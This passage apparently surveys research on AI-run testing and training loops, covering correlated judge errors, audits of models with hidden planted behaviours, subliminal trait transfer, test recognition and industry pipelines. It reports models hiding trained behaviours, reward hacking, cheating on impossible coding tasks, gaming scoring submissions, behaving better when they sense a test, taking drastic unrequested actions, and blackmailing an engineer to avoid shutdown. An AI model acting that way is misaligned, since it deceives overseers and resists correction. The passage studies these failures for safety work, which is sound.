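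One study measured the similarity of two models' writing by how well a compression program could shrink their responses together, adjusting for how often each character occurred. A developer could use this measure to choose an examiner without knowing how it was trained. But the study only compared existing models, so it doesn't show that choosing a dissimilar examiner would improve a loop of testing and training.

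Other work from 2026 also found that models share many of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. The errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of other models.

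### Overlap among the newest judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which response was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

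To show how much a panel loses through such overlap, Hossain and colleagues calculate its effective size. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

By this measure, the three leading models provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges.

The next table applies some of the measured correlations to the yes/no example, with the same error rates of 20% and 15%. It is only an illustration, because the correlations are between two judges, not between a judge and a student.

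| Models compared | Error correlation | Mistakes missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open model | 0.07 | 40 |
| Small open models | 0.20 | 59 |
| Gemini models | 0.40 | 87 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 110 |

An examiner from another company is therefore not necessarily more independent than one from the same family. The small open models' errors were more independent, but these models were right on only about 66% of the pairs. A developer who replaced a leading judge with one of them would get fewer shared errors but more errors overall.

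Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain much of this pattern. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and several strong judges each independently make real errors on 5% of the items. On most of the mislabelled items, all the judges give the right answer and the benchmark counts it as an error. The errors of any two strong judges would then appear to correlate at about 0.40. The same calculation gives only about 0.09 between a strong judge and one that errs on a third of the items. Both figures are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured.

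To check the effect of wrong labels, they changed up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran this check on the small open models, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels matter little.

In a case study in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the answer key for each of six science questions. Two of those answers were right but in a different form from the key. The other four involved shared habits, such as giving the energy released by a reaction per mole when the key gave it per gram, or leaving out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

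### Weaknesses the examiner never tests

A judge can only grade the questions it receives. Suppose a topic makes up one in 1,000 of users' questions but only one in 100,000 of the examiner's. A test of 1,000 items drawn from users' questions would have a 63% chance of including the topic. A test of the same size written by the examiner would have a 1% chance, and it would need about 300,000 items to reach 95%. If the examiner never writes about the topic, a longer test won't include it either.

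Researchers can measure such gaps by planting faults and counting how many an examiner finds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. They used four training procedures for each behaviour, which made 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

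With ordinary conversation alone, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the student to continue, raised this to 58.0%. When Sheshadri and colleagues instead gave Haiku conversations from Petri's standard scenarios, it succeeded in 30.9% of runs.

The effect of Petri's conversations varied widely between behaviours, which the overall rates don't show. Haiku identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the conversations and 17 without them. It identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Petri's long conversations helped reveal deference, but its scenarios concentrate on high-stakes sabotage. A training loop that relied on only one method would remove some faults and leave others, depending on the method.

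Auditors may also depend on a model's statements about itself. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Its success in conversation correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's output mentioned the bias, so rarely mentioned biases were harder to find.

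Direct comparisons with human testers are rarer, but software testing offers one. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared human-written and model-written tests for Python programs with real bugs. Both ran about 85% of the lines of code, but the human-written tests were stronger when nobody had told the model about the bug in advance. A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, just as a question can cover a topic without exposing a model's weakness in it.

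When nobody has planted the faults, the total number is unknown. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) measured how many of 12 confirmed defects in a scientific benchmark different models could find. The models were good at finding different kinds of defect, which is a reason to use several models. But the 12 defects were discovered during the audit, so the measurement leaves out any defect that every auditor missed.

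A developer could estimate how many weaknesses neither of two examiners found by looking at the overlap between their findings. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If the examiners find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> weaknesses and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*. Suppose a student has 100 weaknesses and each examiner finds 40. Independent examiners would have about 16 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 100. Related examiners might have 32 in common, which gives an estimate of 50. Together they would have found 48 weaknesses, so the developer would believe that about 2 were left instead of 52.

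### Traits that pass through training data

An examiner that also writes the student's training answers can pass on a trait that appears nowhere in the text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers.
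2. A program discards every continuation that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different weights. A short calculation shows why the starting point might matter. Suppose the original model has weights *θ*, and a little fine-tuning has given the teacher weights *θ* + *δ*. Let *J* describe how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. If the student starts from *θ* and takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, as measured by squared error, its weights change by about *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. The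 overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

$$\delta^{T}(\eta J^{T}J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

Under this approximation, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the text is about. If the student had started from unrelated weights, *δ* would have no particular meaning for it and the argument would not apply.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared origin matter. The study used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families to compare students of biased teachers with control students that had learned from unbiased numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control, and how much it typically rose in those cases. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

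| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

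Transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. In a test with larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher that favored wolves, and the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without the system prompt used in the student's training, the share was only 12.9%. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia after training all the weights, so it isn't only a product of adapters.

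Many closed loops meet the main condition, a shared origin, because a prompted or modified copy of the student supplies the training signal, as in self-distillation. Tang and colleagues found that training on a teacher's next-word probabilities transferred preferences more consistently and in fewer steps than training on numbers. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

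This matters for repairs like the one Chen and colleagues' agents made when they altered a copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic. If the alteration had side effects, the student could learn those too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones, so a test for the original trait alone might miss some of what they learned.

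A different base model offers less protection when the training data are ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through text, even though researchers had filtered out references to those preferences. Most of these experiments test harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal, and use teachers deliberately given a strong bias. They show that filtering the text is not a reliable safeguard, but not how often a harmful trait would spread in a normal training loop.

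### When consistency preserves a fault

A student that learns from its own answers can't acquire a new teacher's traits, but it can strengthen the traits it already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. Some train the model on the most confident of several answers it gives, or on its own revised draft. Others train it to respond to a leading question as it would to a neutral version.

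They fine-tuned open models to show a known fault, then applied seven such methods and measured the fault again. The three faults were sycophancy about arithmetic, where the model confirms a user's wrong answer; reward hacking; and emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave more generally.

The table shows how often the fault became less common and the average change in percentage points for three methods. The first two use pairs of leading and neutral questions. One matches the model's internal activity on the two questions, and the other matches its answers. The third method trains the model on its own answers without any selection.

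| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Matching internal activity | Matching answers | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, so the answers varied. Their sycophantic models nearly always confirmed and praised the user's answer, which left little variation for training to remove.

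Africa and Mani's results seem to conflict with earlier ones from Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced deception by training a student to give the same answer under pressure as without it. That method works if the answer without pressure is honest. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to neutral questions, so the training copied the sycophancy.

The increase in sycophancy came mainly from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In one comparison, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but lowered it by only 0.2 points in the versions trained to follow instructions. The faults were also artificial, and language models graded many of the results.

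Plain self-training did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the increase comes from the step that selects or revises answers. Sycophancy still rose when an outside judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, selected the answers, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment still fell. J-Zero used the same model as its judge.

### Does a related examiner know where to look?

Perez and colleagues expected a closely related examiner to be good at finding the student's problems. This is plausible for mistakes the student makes only sometimes. Running the same question through the examiner several times shows where its answers vary, and the student's answers will probably vary there too. But if both models always give the same wrong answer, as in the leap-year example, their similarity doesn't help reveal the mistake.

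Goel and colleagues trained student models of seven to nine billion parameters on answers from models of one to three billion, across 15 language tasks. The students improved more on tasks where their errors differed from those of the model supplying the answers. A dissimilar model can supply answers that the student doesn't already have. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after adjustment for the difference in accuracy.

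Africa and Mani found some evidence in the other direction, that a more closely related model can be a better source of training answers. They took a Llama model with eight billion parameters that had learned reward hacking and replaced up to half of the self-generated answers used to repair it. Answers from the original instruction-following model of the same size reduced reward hacking further. Answers from the 70-billion-parameter version made the repair less effective, even though that model was stronger. The experiment covers only one fault, and both sources were from the same family.

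Neither experiment tests which examiner writes better questions, because both changed the source of the answers. A direct test, which none of these papers ran, would give the same student to two equally capable examiners, one related to it and one not. Each would write the same number of questions, an outside source would supply the answers, and the researchers would count the distinct weaknesses each examiner found.

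For now, a developer can have a related examiner write the questions and take the answers from documents, as SPICE did. Those answers can correct a false belief that the examiner and student share, but only if the examiner picks a passage that contradicts the belief and asks about that point.

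## How can one tell whether the student improved or only learned the test?

A student's score can rise after training even though it behaves no better in ordinary use. This can happen for several reasons:

- The retest uses the same kind of item as the training data. A3's student, for example, did much better on A3's own sycophancy queries than on an outside benchmark.
- The judge that graded the training answers also grades the retest, so the student may have learned what that judge likes.
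- The developer tried many methods and reports only the best score.
- The student recognises tests and behaves better on them than elsewhere.
- The training damaged an ability that the test doesn't measure.

### Gains that depend on the judge

In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) studied a loop that revises a piece of work instead of a model's weights. A writer model chooses a question, downloads real data, analyses it and writes a short paper. A program runs the whole project from scratch, and a judge model marks it against 26 criteria. The writer revises the project using the marks and comments, then revises it again after a second marking. Seven models each served as both writer and judge, giving 49 writer-judge pairs. Alexander ran each pair three times, for 147 runs and 440 graded submissions.

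The average mark rose from 59% to 76%, but the size of the rise depended on the judge. It was 13 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 22 with GPT-6 Luna and 32 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's figure is partly due to erratic first marks. It gave zero to four first-round projects by other writers, and no other judge gave any of them a zero. If Haiku had given them 70%, its average first mark would have been 13 points higher, leaving much less room for a rise.

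Haiku also missed a serious fault in its own work. Of its 21 first projects, 15 received zero overall because they presented made-up data as real, but Haiku gave its first projects an average of 9 out of 10 on the criterion for describing the data. GPT-6 Sol gave them 2. The other models gave Haiku's final projects 36% when Haiku had been its own judge and 45% when Claude Opus 5.5 had supplied the feedback. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the difference is only suggestive.

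The average gain held up better. When the six models other than the writer marked the projects, scores rose from 58% to 73%. But feedback accounted for only about half of that gain, since writers that revised twice with the same time and tools, but without marks or comments, reached 65%. Alexander concludes that anyone who claims a benefit for such a loop should compare it with the same model given the same resources and no loop. For a training loop, the equivalent comparison is with a second student trained on the same amount of untargeted data.

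Marks also vary by chance. When a judge marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost four points on average. About half of the changes between the second and third rounds were smaller than this variation. A developer who sees a three-point gain from a single marking therefore can't tell whether the work has improved.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose a student's true score is 50% and the test has 200 items. Chance alone gives the measured score a standard error of

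$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035,$$

or 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose a developer tries 150 training methods, none of which changes the true score. The measured scores will scatter around 50%, and the highest will on average be 2.65 standard errors above it, at about 59%. The developer would report a nine-point gain from a method that does nothing.

The table shows how far the best of several equally good methods is expected to exceed its true score.

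| Methods tried | Test of 200 items | Test of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 5.1 points |

These figures assume that the errors in the scores are independent. If every student answers the same 200 items, an easy selection raises all the scores together and gives no method an advantage. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the effect for 150 methods falls from 9.4 points to 6.6.

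In practice, some methods really are better than others. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the winner of 150 will score about 13 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead will be real. Picking the top method is then sensible, but its score is a bad estimate of how good it is.

A developer can correct this by testing the winner on new items that weren't used to choose it. This removes the upward bias, though with only 200 items the new score still has a margin of error of about seven points. If the student answers the same new items before and after training, and the training changes whether its answer is right on 20% of them, measuring the gain to within three points takes about 850 items. An examiner model can write that many cheaply. The items stay useful only while nobody acts on the results, because a developer who adjusts the method after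 seeing the score is selecting on the new items too.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that the best scores of Anthropic's automated researchers have this upward bias. For each failure, the team used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods, then tested that method in Petri conversations, which had not influenced the search or the choice.

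In Anthropic's earlier study of weak models supervising strong ones, agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe an extreme case in which an agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

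### Students that recognise tests

A student that behaves well only when it recognises a test can appear to improve without changing its behaviour anywhere else. Suppose it fails 20% of the time when it thinks a conversation is real and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. Before training, it recognises 30% of the examiner's conversations as tests, so its measured failure rate is 14.6%. After training on thousands of similar conversations, it recognises 80% of them and the measured rate falls to 5.6%, but it would still fail 20% of the time with real users.

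A student can suspect it is being tested without saying so, so counting how often it mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore use a *realism win rate*. A judge reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and decides which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time.

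Kissane and colleagues used Petri to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on a programming task. In each of five scenarios, the student had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass and the user had told it not to change the tests. Ordinary Petri conversations had a win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the examiner could copy from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The added realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

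Using real material doesn't help when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the student learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with the real material raised it to 19.3%. Sonnet 4.5 was also more likely to mistake a real conversation for a test when the user had asked for something harmful. A developer can't make every test of dangerous behaviour look ordinary, because some of the real situations are unusual too.

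In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the student help the examiner. Before each of the examiner's turns, the copy criticised several drafts, the examiner rewrote them, and the copy picked the one that looked most like real use. The table shows the effect on about 150 Petri scenarios. The last column is a judge's overall rating of how concerning the student's behaviour was.

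| Student | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The student model both selected the drafts and judged the finished transcripts, so part of the gain could be specific to that judge. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, provide a separate check. By their ratings, the students also voiced less suspicion that they were being tested, although GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

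The last column matters most for a training loop because it shows that the same student can fail in different ways on blunt and realistic tests. In ordinary Petri conversations, much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour was taking drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, an order to stand down and no person it could reach, a combination that was rare in the realistic versions. Sonnet 4.6 refused when a blunt scenario stated the harm openly, but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer. A developer who trained and tested Sonnet 4.6 only on blunt scenarios could report a low failure rate without having fixed this weakness.

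Realism also has a drawback, as it did in the second version of Petri. As the examiner's turns became more natural, they became less focused on the behaviour being tested, especially with GPT-5.5. Its critiques took the purpose of the test into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's.

The win rate is an imperfect measure because it depends on how the judging is done. Menon and Aranguri (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judges were more likely to take a test for the real conversation when they read it second, by 30 to 43 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for Opus 4.5. Even with the order balanced, tests won 28% to 45% of the comparisons that Sonnet judged. But when the same judges rated transcripts one at a time, no test scored higher than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of zero. The experiment used only ten tests and ten real conversations,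 but it suggests that a change in win rate under a fixed procedure is more informative than the rate itself.

Another solution, used in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), is to have the examiner take over from a recording of a real, harmless coding session, so that it has less to invent. The student could still recognise the test. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, a summary of their own work, Ahlqvist's team warn that a future model could deliberately misjudge which transcripts look real. They consider it an open problem to show with high confidence that a student doesn't recognise a test.

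### A protocol for the retest

No single check deals with all these faults. The table sets out a protocol that combines several, with the main weakness of each.

| Step | Fault it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write fresh items for every retest | Memorised questions and answers | A learned format, or a repeated error in the key |
| Hold back whole categories and at least one outside dataset | Improvement only on the trained topics | Shortcuts that work on both sets |
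| Use a second judge that took no part in training | Answers that please only the first judge | Tastes and mistakes the judges share |
| Have people label a random sample | Mistakes that all the judges make | Rare mistakes, and those people make too |
| Test other abilities and harmless requests | Damage to the abilities tested | Small losses, and damage elsewhere |
| Train a control student on untargeted data | Gains that any extra training would bring | Flaws in the test that favour the targeted data |
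| Compare test transcripts with real ones | Obvious signs of a test | Recognition that the comparison doesn't reveal |
| Test the winner on new data | Luck in choosing the best attempt | Faults the new data share with the old |

Held-back categories are a weaker safeguard than they seem if they come from the same source as the training data. In Wen and colleagues' mathematics and programming tasks, some methods exploited patterns in the dataset, such as the most common answer to a mathematics problem often being right. Such methods also did well on the separate, harder test sets, so the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they moved two methods from judging chat answers to mathematics and programming, one worked on both and the other failed on programming.

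Alexander's study suggests that a second judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes, but not those that most judges share. He took a good project, made seven copies with one fault in each, and had all seven models mark them. Six models gave zero to the copy with made-up data, while Haiku gave it 100%, so any of the others would have exposed Haiku's mistake. But no other fault lowered the average mark by more than five points from the original's 95%. A copy with the wrong main finding in its headline still earned 92%. For faults like these, even a panel of all seven would have given false reassurance. Varying the examiner helps in a similar way. For the second version of Petri, Anthropic measured its changes with examiners from two developers and judges from three.

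The human sample should include items the judge passed as well as those it failed, because the judge passes errors that it shares with the student model. If people check 200 randomly chosen passes and find no mistakes, the true share of mistakes among the passes is probably below 1.5%. Human labels also help people interpret the judge's scores. Alexander compared models' marks on 56 student projects with those of teaching assistants. Opus 5.5's marks were about 41 points out of 100 lower than the assistants' marks but had the highest correlation with them (0.74). Such a judge could help compare two versions of a student model, but its scores would be useless against a fixed pass mark. Human labels can also help improve the judge. Using 65 labelled transcripts, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that judges agreed better with people when the judges scored one quality at a time.

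For capability checks, the developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and require evidence that the actual loss is smaller. Looking only for a statistically significant drop, as Chen and colleagues did, makes small tests easier to pass because they are more likely to miss a real loss. If training did no harm overall but changed whether the answer was right on 10% of questions, a developer would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of two percentage points. Even a large check can miss problems it doesn't test for. Hashmi and colleagues' student, for example, fell into repetitive loops more often even though its average over 17 benchmarks rose.

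The developer tests the winner on new data last, after settling the training method, the judges and the standard for success. If the winner fails, the developer can try again, but needs another unused dataset to confirm the next winner.

### When people can't judge the result either

The protocol relies on people to settle what the models can't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this fails for some of the most important questions in AI safety. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. They argue that the results could be badly misleading, even assuming the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

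They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. An example is deciding how much an honesty test, or an experiment on a deliberately flawed model, reveals about how a more advanced system will behave. More human labels wouldn't help, because they would repeat the same error.

Training can make such errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, use arguments that people can't follow, and produce more work than reviewers can read carefully. The same can happen in a closed loop that trains on human approval, since each round removes only the failures that somebody recognised.

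Combining results is also difficult because they may share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all rest on the same unstated assumption. Suppose each paper would wrongly clear an unsafe model 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would do so once in ten billion cases. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared assumption is false and makes all ten papers wrong, the risk is at least 5%, however many more papers of the same kind the agents produce. A validation protocol has the same problem if all its tests rest on one mistaken idea of good behaviour.

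In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely depend on this, because the mistake might come to light only after developers have released a dangerous model.

This argument is about future systems, and the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but those attempts were caught by researchers, and they also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* replies that repairing known failures is comparatively safe, since benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a repair worked. That is a good answer if the benchmarks are sound, but somebody still has to judge whether they represent the behaviour that matters.

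Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches, each with an unsolved problem. Developers could train models on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to hard ones, but confirming that it had would require a way to measure performance on the hard ones. Or they could split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, but some parts would still need judgment, and existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. The researchers suggest practising on questions whose answers are already known, such as those that experts can judge and others can't. An experiment could then measure how often non-experts reach the right conclusion with a model's help.

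## How much of the loop do developers run, and what do people still decide?

In four systems that developers described in 2026, models do much of the testing, diagnosis and repair, while people set the goals and usually decide what to release.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2026) announced in March that its model M2.7 had tested and revised a programming system for more than 100 rounds without human help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic changed Claude's safety training after an assessment during training exposed harmful behaviour. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its mistakes with real customers of Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that trains small models to do better on a given benchmark.

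| | MiniMax's 100-round run | Claude's safety training | CARE | AutoTrainess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tests | Internal test sets | Anthropic's scenarios and automated audits | Real conversations, and simulated cases built from company rules | Seven existing benchmarks |
| Who or what grades | Internal evaluations, compared by M2.7 | Automated assessments | An outside model, and records of what the system did | The benchmarks' own scoring |
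| What changes | Code, instructions and settings around a model | Weights | Weights, and faulty tools or rules | Weights of small models |
| Who keeps or rejects a change | M2.7 | Researchers | A score threshold, a trial with customers, then a person | The agent |

All four teams measured their own results, and none of them reports that an outside group has repeated the work.

### What changes between rounds

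In MiniMax's run, M2.7 changed the scaffold, the program that gives a language model instructions, runs its tools and passes back the results. In each round, M2.7 read records of failed programming tasks, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code and ran the tests again. It then compared the scores and kept or reversed the change.

M2.7 found three kinds of improvement. It searched for better sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. It wrote more specific working instructions, such as to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it once. It also added a check that detects when the model is stuck in a loop. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, mentions "better parameter combinations", but the parameters MiniMax names in its announcement are all sampling settings, not weights. By MiniMax's description,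 the run changed no weights, so it was a loop of testing and revision without training.

MiniMax reports a 30% gain on its internal tests but doesn't give the scores before and after, so a score that started at 50% could have risen to either 65% or 80%. It also doesn't mention a final check on tasks that M2.7 had not used to choose its changes. Without one, part of the gain may be luck, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 150 training methods.

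The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the 30% is an internal measurement. MiniMax has since published M2.7 on Hugging Face, so outsiders can test the finished model, but they would need the company's scaffold and tests to repeat the 100-round run.

M2.7 also helped with experiments that did train models, so early versions may have influenced the weights of the final one. A researcher on MiniMax's reinforcement learning team discusses an idea with the model, which reviews the literature, prepares the data and starts the experiment. While the experiment runs, the model reads the logs, fixes code and adjusts settings. People plan the work and review it before major decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 can do 30% to 50% of this work, but the estimate doesn't show how much better the resulting models were.

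Model-written tests affect the weights of MiniMax's models more directly in another part of their training. The company builds command-line exercises from questions and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow. For each exercise, an agent writes a test script and sets up an environment to run it in. The system then removes hints from the instructions and prioritizes versions that a reference model often fails.

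Human specialists do more when the exercise is to build a whole application. They write task templates and criteria for grading the results, and an agent opens each finished application and tries its buttons and forms. Specialists also diagnosed some faults themselves, such as earlier models' overuse of gradient backgrounds on web pages. To correct this, they wrote design guidelines and had a model follow them while producing examples. MiniMax then removed parts of the guidelines from the training examples so that the student model would learn to follow them without being told.

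OpenAI has made similar claims about AI-assisted development. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex helped its developers debug the training run, handle deployment and assess the results of tests. That description doesn't include writing tests.

### Who works out what went wrong

At Anthropic, people did most of the diagnosis. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training. Among other faults, the assessment found *agentic misalignment*, where a model that can act on its own does something harmful to reach its goal. In one fictional scenario, Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

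Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, other training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. Their experiments supported the last explanation. Nearly all the safety data came from ordinary chats where Claude had no tools. They think Claude fell back in the unfamiliar setting on what it had learned before safety training, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

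Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples that resembled the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios, and a judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even less well. They believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging how to behave in these situations.

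Better explanations in the training data made a larger difference. The researchers gave Claude extra instructions when it wrote the answers, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed those instructions before training. The new answers gave ethical reasons for behaving well, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

Training on another dataset, with much less text, lowered the rate to about 1%. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted and revised the user's question, wrote an answer, then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%. Claude wrote nearly all the data, but researchers had worked out the likely cause, chosen the type of conversation and designed the steps.

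CARE leaves more of the diagnosis to an outside model from a leading developer, which inspects the student's conversations around the clock. It can see the dialogue, the order records and the company's rules, but not which model wrote the replies or how anyone else has scored them. It looks for suspicious conversations and analyses them. An independent reviewer then challenges each analysis, and only confirmed failures can lead to training.

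The outside model also looks for the cause of a wrong reply, which may be a broken tool or a badly written rule. The staff responsible for the faulty part then repair it, because training the student to work around the fault would be like adding reasoning exercises when the real problem was Baidu's missing end-of-text marker.

If the student was at fault, the system finds its first wrong decision and cuts the conversation there. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the smallest correction the student could have made with the information it had at the time, and a separate verifier checks it. The student then answers again from the same point and trains by self-distillation. Its teacher is a frozen copy of itself that can read the diagnosis and the correction. Jiang and colleagues keep the student out of inspection and diagnosis because they expect a model that diagnoses its own failures to reinforce its errors.

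In AutoTrainess, the agent makes the diagnosis without human review. After each training run, it tests the new version, reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether each main fault comes from the data, the training or the way the prompt is presented. It then plans the next run. In one set of experiments with GPT-5.4 as the agent, only 7 of 111 attempts produced an improvement that the agent kept.

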